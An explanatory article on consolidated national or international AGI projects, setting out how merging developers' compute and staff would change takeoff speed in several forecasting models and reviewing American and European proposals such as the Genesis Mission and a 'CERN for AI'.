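# Consolidated national or joint AGI projects and the speed of AI takeoff

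## What a consolidated AGI project is, and why takeoff models describe a single developer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Each has its own chips, researchers and secrets. A consolidated AGI project would put several developers' chips, researchers and knowledge under one management. In most versions, a government or group of governments would run it. Common names for such a project are "Manhattan Project for AI" and "CERN for AI".

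A merger on that scale could change who controls the most capable AI systems and the speed of takeoff, which is how quickly AI goes from partly automating research or the economy to far exceeding human ability. Tom Davidson, who built one of the best-known models of takeoff, argues in the *Takeoff speeds report* that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world. As a result, he argues, fewer actors matter and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive advantage over the rest.

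Most quantitative models of takeoff, including Davidson's, describe a single developer. No developer today has all the relevant chips and staff, so these models fit a field merged into one project better than they fit today's field of separate developers. Modellers meant different things by a single developer, which affects how much better the fit is.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute is processing capacity for training and running AI. Forecasters count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, or in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. These units don't capture improvements in software, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less arithmetic. Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy therefore uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. One FLOP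 of training with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. Halving the arithmetic a task needs raises a developer's effective compute as much as doubling its number of chips.

Measuring chips and ideas on one scale makes the models manageable, but it is crude. The research institute Epoch AI, whose own model uses this measure, acknowledges in *GATE* (2025) that a single number cannot distinguish a trick that achieves an existing ability with less compute from a breakthrough that makes a new ability possible. The number also cannot show that some training steps must run one after another, however many chips are available. This constraint would limit a merged project with an enormous pool of chips more than any other developer.

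### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is essentially a model of economic growth. Its online documentation, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function calculates output from labour, capital and AI, and having more of one input only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

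At each time step, the simulation multiplies software quality, arithmetic per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute in the world's largest training run. The size of that run determines the share of human cognitive tasks that AI can do. AI then takes over those tasks, including some in hardware and software research, so the next step brings faster progress and a larger run.

Davidson measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would take 10,000 times more effective compute, though anything from ten times to a hundred million times seemed plausible. Rising investment alone would take about eight years to provide that increase. With AI helping with the research, the best-guess run took five. Across 10,000 simulations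 with varied assumptions, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve years, and the median date for AGI was 2043. (The online documentation gives 3.6 years and 2045, presumably from a different version of the model.) The dates depend heavily on how much compute AGI needs. When Davidson cut the median requirement from about 10^36 FLOP, using 2020 algorithms, to about 10^31, AGI arrived in 2033 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

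Davidson's model pools the world's money, researchers and chips instead of assigning them to a particular developer. Once investors "wake up" to AI's potential, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson expected that share to be about a tenth within a few years. Because the model has no trade secrets, whoever does the largest run uses about a tenth of the chips but gets all of the world's software progress without paying for it.

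### GATE

Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. In the model, investment increases effective compute, which automates tasks and so raises economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Davidson used rules of thumb for how fast spending would rise, whereas GATE has a decision-maker, a "social planner", that divides the output of the entire world economy between consumption, AI and other capital to maximize the welfare of a representative household over time.

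According to the post that launched the model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), that planner's investment in compute may pass 10% of world GDP, roughly fifty times the level at the time. Growth during automation runs at 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3% a year, and within two decades the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI. Epoch AI called this result unrealistic and advised against treating any of the outputs as precise predictions. Its essay *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres.

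*GATE* uses a planner to avoid arbitrary choices about market structure and to keep the computation feasible. As a result, *GATE* acknowledges, the model leaves out competition between AI labs, market power, and the strategic reasons a firm might have for holding a system back or rushing it out, so it may get the pace of progress wrong.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, is much narrower. It leaves out the wider economy and follows one "AGI project" with its own staff and chips. The project divides its chips among training, experiments and running AI coders. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the project can do. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how valuable each experiment is.

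In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, explained why research taste gets most of the attention. As he recalled the model, even unlimited coding labour would speed research up only about fifteenfold, because the supply of chips would still limit experiments. Doubling taste doubles the value of every experiment. If better software raises taste faster than new ideas get harder to find, progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

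Takeoff in this model starts with an Automated Coder, an AI that can take over all of the project's coding, and ends with superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 version gave a 26% chance of going from the first to the second within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing. These figures are not directly comparable with Davidson's three years, which end at AGI. The AI Futures Project also defines AGI more strictly, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

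The group revised the model in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Earlier versions let new algorithms take effect without the months of training needed to put them into an AI system. The update simulates the leading developer's training run, which makes the forecast takeoff somewhat slower. It also makes explicit that the model tracks the leading developer's progress. An AI now counts as an Automated Coder if "the leading AI company", forced to choose, would keep its coding AI and let its human programmers go.

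That company represents whichever developer is in the lead. Much of the update's evidence on coding speed and revenue comes from Anthropic, but Lifland recalled on AXRP that OpenAI had probably been ahead in early 2024.

### Two meanings of "one developer"

The single developer in a takeoff model can represent the whole field combined, as in the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, or only the leading company, as in the AI Futures Model. These two approaches currently give very different inputs. If five companies had 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 units of research compute, the input would be 100 units under the first approach and 30 under the second.

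The figure of 100 is too high because five companies working in secret duplicate many of each other's experiments and discoveries. The figure of 30 is too low because the leader learns from the other four. They publish some of their results, their researchers change jobs and talk socially, and spies steal some of the rest.

If the five merge, the leading developer is the whole field, and both modellers enter 100. The pooling factor, k, is the merged project's input divided by what the leader would have had without the merger, which here is 100/30, or about 3.3. Research would not go 3.3 times faster, because people and experiments get in each other's way. Modellers allow for this with a parallelisation exponent, λ, which is usually below 1. Multiplying the input by k multiplies the rate of progress by k to the power λ.

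Even then the match would be imperfect, because a national merger leaves out foreign developers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives 12% as a reasonable guess for China's share of compute, so a merger of every American company would have close to the field's total but not all of it. Putting the companies under one management also would not make them act like the planner in GATE, which maximises everyone's consumption and, in the basic version of the model, foresees the future perfectly. A defence ministry racing a rival has a different goal and knows much less about the future.

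Simulating a merger in the AI Futures Model by multiplying the leader's input by k also counts some of the rivals' contribution twice. Lifland told AXRP that the team estimates how quickly ideas get harder to find by fitting the model to historical data from about 2012 or 2015 onwards. During those years the leading developer drew on everyone else's papers, and the model has no separate term for that, so the leader's measured productivity already includes some of what rivals contributed.

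### Is there really a front-runner?

The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, takes place almost entirely inside one fictional company whose rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. Critics objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together, that they differed in important ways, and that a story with one front-runner leaves out the race between them. The same objection applies to any takeoff model that tracks only the leading developer.

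Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, now expects a close race. The team settled on one company when OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and by the time the gap had narrowed, the plot was too hard to change. Lifland added on AXRP that they could probably have predicted this. OpenAI's early lead came mostly from a head start in using far more compute than anyone else, so the race would tighten as compute spread to other developers. Even the gap between countries is short. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put Chinese models about four months behind on a composite of benchmarks, but said the true gap was probably wider.

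Lifland thinks that in a close race the public would probably see AI closer to what the companies have internally, and that the companies, which do not trust each other, might race harder. He also thinks that more centres of power could check one another, although a government that favoured one company might let it crush competitors that were nearly as capable.

The objection probably has a modest effect on forecasts of speed. If three companies are level, a model of the leader describes each of them about equally well, though it gets lead time, secrecy and the number of people in charge wrong. But the objection matters a great deal for consolidation, because a merger adds most when the race is close. A leader with 80% of the field's compute would gain only a quarter more by absorbing everyone else (k = 1.25), while one of five equal companies would end up with five times as much compute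 as it had.

The companies may not stay this close. Once AI does most of the research, the company with the best AI systems for research could pull away from the others. Davidson's point that fast takeoffs leave fewer relevant actors also suggests this. Single-developer models would then become accurate at about the time they start to matter most. So far, however, the gap Lifland described has narrowed.

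### Kinds of consolidated project

Proposals for a merger differ first in who would lead it. One state might run the project through a ministry or the armed forces. Several states might run it jointly, with a treaty and some way of dividing votes. Or a company might keep managing the project while a state supplies money, electricity, security and perhaps chips from the company's competitors. This last arrangement can develop gradually, without a formal merger, if a government keeps favouring one developer.

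Consolidated projects also differ in what they pool. A shared computing centre pools chips but leaves the research teams separate. Companies could also pool only knowledge, by sharing results under a secrecy agreement, which would improve everyone's software without transferring any chips. Only a full merger pools compute, staff and knowledge. The structure of the AI Futures Model suggests that this difference matters because a project that gains coders but no chips will soon have experiments waiting for compute.

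Consolidated projects also differ in whether private frontier development continues alongside them. If it does, the new project is one more competitor, possibly a very large one, and a model that treats the whole field as a single developer still fits badly. A project is exclusive if frontier development outside it is forbidden or impossible. Exclusivity has geographic limits, because a government can close the private laboratories on its own territory but have no say over those abroad.

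The term "Manhattan Project for AI" refers to the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. That programme is the standard example of a crash programme, a research effort with a fixed goal and exceptional money, priority and urgency. Applied to AI, the term means a project that one state leads, usually in secret, and that pools compute and staff. The role of private companies is less clear. Some people who use the term mean a takeover of the leading laboratories, while others mean a burst of public spending alongside them. It is also unclear how widely knowledge would be shared, since the original programme kept most of its staff ignorant of everything beyond their own task.

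CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, funded jointly by its member states. They share a machine that none of them could easily afford alone, most of the scientists who use it work for universities elsewhere, and the laboratory publishes its results. A "CERN for AI" is therefore a project run by several states, but the label covers proposals ranging from a shared computing centre for academics, which would leave AI companies unaffected, to an international body with a monopoly on frontier development. CERN never had a monopoly on particle physics, so the monopoly proposal is modelled on it only loosely.

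The Communist Party had probably not consolidated China's AI projects, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, although China might seem the most likely place for a merger under one state. Its writers thought they would probably have heard about a consolidation by then, but they note that they are not China experts.

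## How merging developers changes speed inside a takeoff model

In a takeoff model, a merged project gets a head start from having more chips for training AI systems, and its software progresses faster because it has more chips and people for research. Both effects depend on the pooling factor k and can be worked out with simple algebra. The values of k and the growth rates in the examples are illustrative, not estimates of what a real merger would add.

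### A head start in training compute

Suppose the leading developer's compute grows g-fold every year, and a merger multiplies it by k overnight. Without the merger, the leader would have needed t years to get there, where g^t = k. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln k / ln g

If k and g are both 4.5, the merger gains one year. If the merger gives the leader 2.5 times as much compute, and its compute was growing 3.4-fold a year, the gain is 0.92/1.22 years, or about nine months.

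This gain happens once. If the merged project's compute then grows at the old rate, the project stays nine months ahead of where it would have been. The same merger saves more time when compute is growing slowly. At g = 1.5, having 2.5 times as much compute saves 2.3 years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A merger after a slowdown like that would save more time than a merger before it.

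The formula assumes that multiplying compute by k is equally useful at any scale. Whitfill and colleagues found some support for this in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms at several sizes. They measured time horizon, which is how long a software task can be, in human working time, before an AI system fails at it more than half the time. Multiplying training compute by a given factor multiplied the time horizon by a roughly constant factor, over about four orders of magnitude. The gains shrank slightly for the largest models, and the researchers did not consider evidence from two families decisive.

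Nine months of compute growth is also less than nine months of AI progress, because the leader's software keeps improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of software progress that range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If software improves threefold a year and compute grows 3.4-fold, effective compute grows 10.2-fold, and 2.5 times as much compute is equivalent to slightly less than five months of progress. The merged project gains the other four months only if pooling also improves its software.

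### A burst of software progress

Let S be the quality of a project's software. *GATE*, the AI Futures Model and most other takeoff models use some version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of S = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

R is research input, including researchers and the chips they use for experiments, and a is a constant. The parallelisation exponent λ is what *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same research effort produces about a quarter less growth each time software quality doubles.

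A merger multiplies R by k. Software quality cannot change instantly, so at first only the growth rate changes, rising by a factor of k^λ. With k = 4 and λ = 0.5, software progress doubles in speed. But faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the S^(−β) term starts to lower the growth rate again.

Suppose R grows g-fold a year with or without the merger. Software can grow at a steady rate only if S^β rises as fast as R^λ, which requires S to grow λ/β times as fast as R. This rate doesn't depend on k, so the merged project eventually returns to the old growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues derived the same steady rate in a model where compute is the only research input. They estimate that the adjustment has a half-life of months because compute is growing so quickly. With k = 4, λ = 0.5 and g = 3.4, half of the extra growth is gone after eight months and three quarters after eighteen.

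The merged project does keep better software. On the steady path S is proportional to R^(λ/β), so multiplying R by k makes software k^(λ/β) times better than it would have been on the same date without the merger. With k = 4, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, it is 5.7 times better. Software in this example improves 4.6-fold a year anyway, so the lasting gain equals about fourteen months of progress.

The formula ln k / ln g also gives fourteen months for k = 4 and g = 3.4. The two results match because λ and β cancel when the software gain is converted into time. If a merger multiplies both training compute and research input by k, and both keep growing at the old rate, the project ends up ln k / ln g years ahead of where the leader alone would have been. In the earlier example, with k = 2.5, the merged project gains nearly five months at once and another four gradually, as its software improves.

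### When AI does the research

Once AI systems do the research, the number of human researchers no longer limits R. AI researchers run on chips, and better software means that the same chips can run more of them, or more capable ones. So R rises in proportion to S. With a fixed stock of chips, R = c · k · S, where c is another constant, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = a · (c · k)^λ · S^(λ−β)

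If λ is smaller than β, growth slows as software improves. If the two are equal, growth is steady. If λ is larger, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which is a software intelligence explosion. In the equation, S then becomes infinite within a finite time. Real software would reach some limit first, and *GATE* lets users set this limit anywhere from 50 to 100 million times the quality of software at the start of 2025.

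Because k is not part of the exponent λ − β, a merger can neither cause nor prevent an explosion. The AI Futures Model's test for an explosion, which is based on research taste, also does not depend on the size of the project.

Pooling makes growth k^λ times as fast at every level of software quality, so any given amount of progress takes 1/k^λ of the time. With k = 4 and λ = 0.5, progress that would have taken twelve months takes six. The same speedup applies when λ is smaller than β, although progress still eventually fades.

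Some delays would not shrink this much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier training runs can take three months or more. There is no direct evidence on how much such waits would slow progress. If four of the twelve months were unavoidable waiting, the merger would cut only the other eight months to four, and takeoff would last eight months in total.

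A merger years before takeoff makes takeoff start sooner but not go faster, at least if compute grows at the same steady rate either way. Suppose AI takes over research at a particular level of effective compute. The merged project reaches that level ln k / ln g years sooner, but with only the chips and software that the leader alone would have had on reaching it later, so takeoff lasts just as long from that point. A merger just before takeoff gets the full k^λ speed-up, because the project enters takeoff with more chips than the leader would have had alone.

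### Pooling staff without chips

These calculations assume that a merger multiplies every research input by k. If a merger pools only staff or only chips, the gain depends on how easily researchers and chips can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A project that is short of chips can make up for it with more researchers when σ is high. When σ is zero, every experiment needs a fixed amount of each, so adding researchers without adding chips produces no extra research.

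Suppose staff and chips contribute equally to research before a merger, and the merger quadruples the staff but adds no chips. If staff and chips are perfect substitutes, research input rises 2.5-fold. If their elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, research input doubles, and if σ is 0, it does not rise at all. Research input quadruples only if the merger quadruples the chips too.

The AI Futures Model uses a σ of about 0.87, which makes coding labour and experiment compute slight complements. It also applies diminishing returns to each, with an exponent of 0.5 for coding labour and 0.65 for compute. With four times as much of both, the project would run experiments 2 to 2.5 times as fast. Size alone doesn't improve research taste, because the model averages taste across researchers. Merging five equally good teams leaves the average unchanged unless the new management keeps only the best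 people.

The evidence on σ itself is poor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains the first estimate for frontier AI companies, but the result depends on how experiments are modelled. Compute and labour are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but σ is near zero in an alternative model that accounts for the increasing compute needed for frontier-scale experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who made both estimates, later joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive.

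The disagreement is about how well experiments that use little compute can show what works in the largest systems. They may reveal little, but Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and might learn to do it better.

If σ is near zero, a software intelligence explosion is less likely, because additional AI researchers would be left waiting for chips. A merger would then be one of the few quick ways to speed up research, since new chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build. Once AI does the research, pooling chips adds labour as well as experiments, so human staff matter much less to the size of k.

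### What rivals already learn from each other

Because the leader already learns from its rivals, a merger adds less to its research than their share of the field suggests. Take a leader that does 25% of the field's research. If nothing its rivals discover ever reaches it, merging with them gives k = 100/25 = 4. But if half of their work reaches it anyway, its input is already 25 + 37.5 = 62.5, and k is only 1.6. More generally,

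k = 1 / (s + f · (1 − s))

where s is the leader's share of the research and f is the fraction of its rivals' work that reaches it.

With this correction and λ = 0.5, the merger speeds up software progress by 26% instead of doubling it, and a twelve-month takeoff shrinks to nine and a half months instead of six. The correction applies only to research, because chips do not leak between companies as ideas do. The leader's training compute still rises fourfold, so a calculation that uses the same k for training and research will get at least one of them wrong.

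The fraction f would probably fall during a takeoff. If an idea takes four months to spread, that delay is a third of a one-year takeoff but only a thirtieth of a ten-year one. Companies might also guard their results more closely as those results became more valuable. For research, k could therefore rise from about 1.6 towards 4 when AI began to do most of the work. But the leader's own share might grow over the same period, which would push k back down.

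Leaks also weaken the incentive to do research, because a company pays the full cost of a discovery but shares the benefit. *GATE* can include this effect through an optional setting for the gap between the social and private returns to research, which ranges from 2 to 20 and defaults to 8. A merged project would keep more of the benefit of its discoveries, giving it a reason to spend more on research than the separate companies did. The pooling factor leaves out this incentive because it only adds up what the companies already have.

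### How large are λ and β?

Forecasters know more about the ratio λ/β, which they call r, than about either exponent. On the steady path, software grows r times as fast as research input, so they can calculate r from those two growth rates. If r is above 1, fully automated research would accelerate.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a note for the research group Forethought, explains r as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. It lists Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for problem solvers. These figures count only efficiency. Including the new abilities that better software gives AI raises r, while a shortage of compute for experiments lowers it. The note cites an estimate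 of 1.2 after such adjustments, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that software alone produces accelerating progress at about 50%.

Chan and colleagues report more recent work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A merger at the start with k = 4 and λ = 0.5 would cut that to about nine months. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

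Much of the uncertainty comes from the growth rates. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, so research input may have grown roughly threefold. If software improved threefold a year, r is 1, which is right on the threshold. If it improved tenfold, the highest of their estimates, r is 2.1, far above the threshold.

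Even a high r does not mean that an explosion has begun, because AI does not yet do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI research would have to become 15% more productive with each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI results on many benchmarks, for progress to accelerate by itself. They roughly estimated that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents was 9% and rising. If that is right, a merger in late 2026 would produce the burst that fades, though the speed-up might last if automation crossed the threshold soon afterwards.

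How much a merger changes speed depends more on λ than on r, but λ is harder to measure because growth rates give only the ratio of the two. *GATE* takes its λ of 0.4 for human researchers from data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, because those data were by far the best. Dividing by an r of 1.25 gives a β of 0.32. For money, *GATE* lowers λ to 0.14, on the grounds that extra spending buys less than a proportional increase in researchers. With these values, quadrupling the number of researchers would speed up software progress by 74%, while quadrupling the budget would speed it up by 21%.

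Other models use higher values. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model had a default of 0.7, and lowering it to 0.1 delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045 in the best-guess run. The range of values in use makes a big difference to what a merger does to a takeoff that would otherwise last twelve months:

| λ | Where the value comes from | Months with k = 4 | Months with k = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | *GATE*, low end for researchers | 8.5 | 10.7 |
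| 0.4 | *GATE*, central value for researchers | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | AI Futures Model, coding labour | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | Full Takeoff Model | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 1 | *GATE*, high end for researchers | 3.0 | 7.5 |

λ may be higher inside a merged project because one management could stop teams from repeating experiments that rival companies now keep secret from each other. Copies of an AI system may also share what they learn more easily than people do.

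But the λ that applies to a merger could also be lower than the one that drives an explosion. A merger puts more researchers and chips to work in parallel, which is when people duplicate each other's work. Better software can instead make each AI researcher faster or more capable, and a team of the same size that works twice as fast has no more duplication than before. If the merger's λ is lower, the explosion could be fast even if the merger adds little to its speed.

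## The case that one national project would reach AGI sooner

Supporters of a national project usually base their case on computing power rather than on models of takeoff. They argue that more computing power makes AI more capable, but that America's is split among several companies, so each can use only a fraction of it. A government could put all of it into one project and get power stations and data centres built faster than a company can. On this argument, the project would reach AGI sooner than the separate companies would.

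There is fairly good evidence that capability rises with compute, including Whitfill and colleagues' findings on task length. That compute is also divided among companies. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Epoch AI, 2025), Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation would give the largest American project four to five times as much compute, which implies that the leading company has only 20–25% of the total.

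The US government has powers that companies lack. Under the Defense Production Act it can make suppliers fill its orders before anyone else's, and it invoked the act over 100 times during the COVID pandemic. Berg and Ho think it could also use the act to requisition electricity. The government can also shorten its permitting procedures and offer federal land. But it could do most of this for separate companies too, so faster construction is a better argument for government help than for a merger.

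Reaching AGI "first" can mean reaching it sooner than separate companies would, or reaching it before China. A project that stopped Chinese spies from copying American work could keep the United States ahead without building AGI any sooner. Many supporters care more about beating China than about saving time, which may be why they seldom say how much time a merger would save.

### What American supporters propose

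Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in June 2024 in *The Project*, the fourth chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The project would gather the West's best scientists and "use every GPU we can find". (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing.) Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would join, giving the project control of the whole chip supply chain.

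Aschenbrenner expected an explosion in AI capabilities to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. He did not say when separate companies would reach those points, so his dates do not show how much time a national project would save. The decade's progress in a year that he described would come from a hundred million AI systems doing AI research. Separate companies that had automated their research could hope for something similar, though each would have fewer chips.

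On this schedule, the merger would happen shortly before AI takes over research, which is when pooling chips shortens takeoff most. Aschenbrenner would prefer the government to act a couple of years earlier, because it would need that time to tighten security, prepare officials and build "a functioning merged lab". If he is right about how long this takes, a government that waited until takeoff had started would gain little speed by merging the labs.

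Most of the chapter is about other benefits. Aschenbrenner argues that startups cannot keep their secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that no chief executive should control what Aschenbrenner expects to be the most powerful weapon. He also wants a lead large enough that the project could use some of it for safety, for instance by delaying a training run for three months, although it would then lose part of the time it had gained.

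*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a programme, also starts from the threat of espionage and sabotage. According to the study, the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. This argument concerns who else gets AGI, and it would hold even if the merged project were no faster.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, put more emphasis on speed in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI, and all 12 commission members voted for the report. The commission defined AGI more strictly than most people do, as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

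The commission asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement. Suppliers must fill DX orders ahead of all others.

The recommendation does not require the companies to merge. The contracts and the rating could help the whole industry get chips and electrical equipment sooner, so everyone's compute might grow faster. But if every AI company has the same priority, the rating does not change how they divide the chips. In a takeoff model, the growth rate g would rise and the pooling factor k would stay at 1. The commission did not estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive.

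### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy, whose laboratories grew out of the original Manhattan Project, compared AI development to that project in 2025. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in the department's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). At the event, more than 1,000 government scientists tried out AI models on their research. In July, Wright called the AI race "the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*.

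President Trump then launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order also invokes the Manhattan Project, but it is mainly about using AI for science. It directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that connects its supercomputers with federal datasets, AI models and automated laboratories, and to apply it to at least 20 national challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

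The promised speed-up is therefore in science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) sets a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. Some of that gain might eventually benefit AI, since semiconductors are among the priority fields, but the department did not promise an earlier date for AGI.

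Genesis also leaves the AI companies separate. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of memorandums of understanding. OpenAI's memorandum commits it to little. *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published by OpenAI, describes the purpose as exploring opportunities for further work together. Trump's order directs the energy secretary to set policies that protect the partners' trade secrets, whereas a merger would pool them.

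Around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by November 2026, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Companies had committed another $2.5 billion, including computing time and access to their models. So government scientists can use some of the companies' chips, but the companies keep control of them.

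Funding is also in dispute. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed capping Genesis work at about $468 million instead. Darío Gil, the programme's director, told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting its impact. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he also denied accounts of his office diverting other research money to Genesis.

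In its first year Genesis supported 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the latest 12 large awards, worth $159 million in total. They include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and software for running particle accelerators. ("Super Intelligence" is now the department's name for AI in general. It does not mean AI that far exceeds human ability.)

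### A European project to catch up

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published the most detailed plan for Europe, *Building CERN for AI*, in January 2025. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had already called for such an institution. The proposed institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada would control it, and industry would provide some of the money.

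The new institution would fund outside researchers and employ its own teams, especially for work that needs secrecy. It would specialize in AI that people can trust, which CFG hopes would encourage European businesses to adopt the technology. It would work closely with private companies without absorbing them.

Europe starts far behind. CFG notes that the EU capped spending on compute at €400 million for each of its "AI factories", the computing centres it provides for startups and academics. That would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, while OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. CFG wants its institution to be able to advance the world's most capable AI "one day", though not necessarily from the start.

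CFG does not estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive. Merely catching up with the American leader would not directly bring the date forward. To speed up AGI's arrival, the project would have to overtake the leader, make discoveries the leader could use, or frighten the leader into going faster.

The plan also fits poorly with the American argument. CFG argues that Europe still has a chance because the richest developer will not necessarily win, and cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did well with relatively few resources. If so, pooling America's chips would be less decisive than its supporters expect. But CFG still thinks compute matters, and much of the plan's budget would go on it.

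### The claimed speed-ups compared

The only numerical estimate of a speed-up comes from Berg and Ho. They asked what would happen if the US government started a national project, consolidated private compute and spent as large a share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme, though they were not proposing that it do so.

| Project | Would it merge the leading companies? | Money | How much sooner? |
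|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's "Project" | Yes | Trillions of dollars | No estimate; superintelligence by 2030 |
| The commission's AGI programme | Not required | No figure | No estimate |
| Genesis Mission | No | Over $5 billion from agencies, $2.5 billion from industry | No estimate for AGI; scientific productivity doubles within a decade |
| CFG's "CERN for AI" | No | €30–35 billion over three years | No estimate; aims to catch up |
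| Berg and Ho's hypothetical project | Yes | Up to $244 billion a year | Compute for training arrives two years sooner, with one year from consolidation alone |

### How Epoch AI's researchers got two years

Berg and Ho calculated the size of the largest training run the project could do by the end of 2027, once from the budget and once from chip sales.

Spending at the Apollo programme's peak rate would come to $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho assumed three years of this, with 80% going on hardware. An H100 performs about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar of its price, and they expected newer chips to improve on that by 30% a year. They then supposed that all the chips would work on one training run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their maximum speed. Lower-precision arithmetic would double the output. This gives

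0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10^9 × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

For the second calculation, Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's revenue and assumed that the American share of the world's AI compute would stay the same. The United States would add an average of $230 billion a year to the roughly $99 billion of AI training hardware it already had. The total would equal 27 million H100s, which they calculated would be enough for a training run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP. With the speed and precision assumed in the first calculation, the same chips could do about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP.

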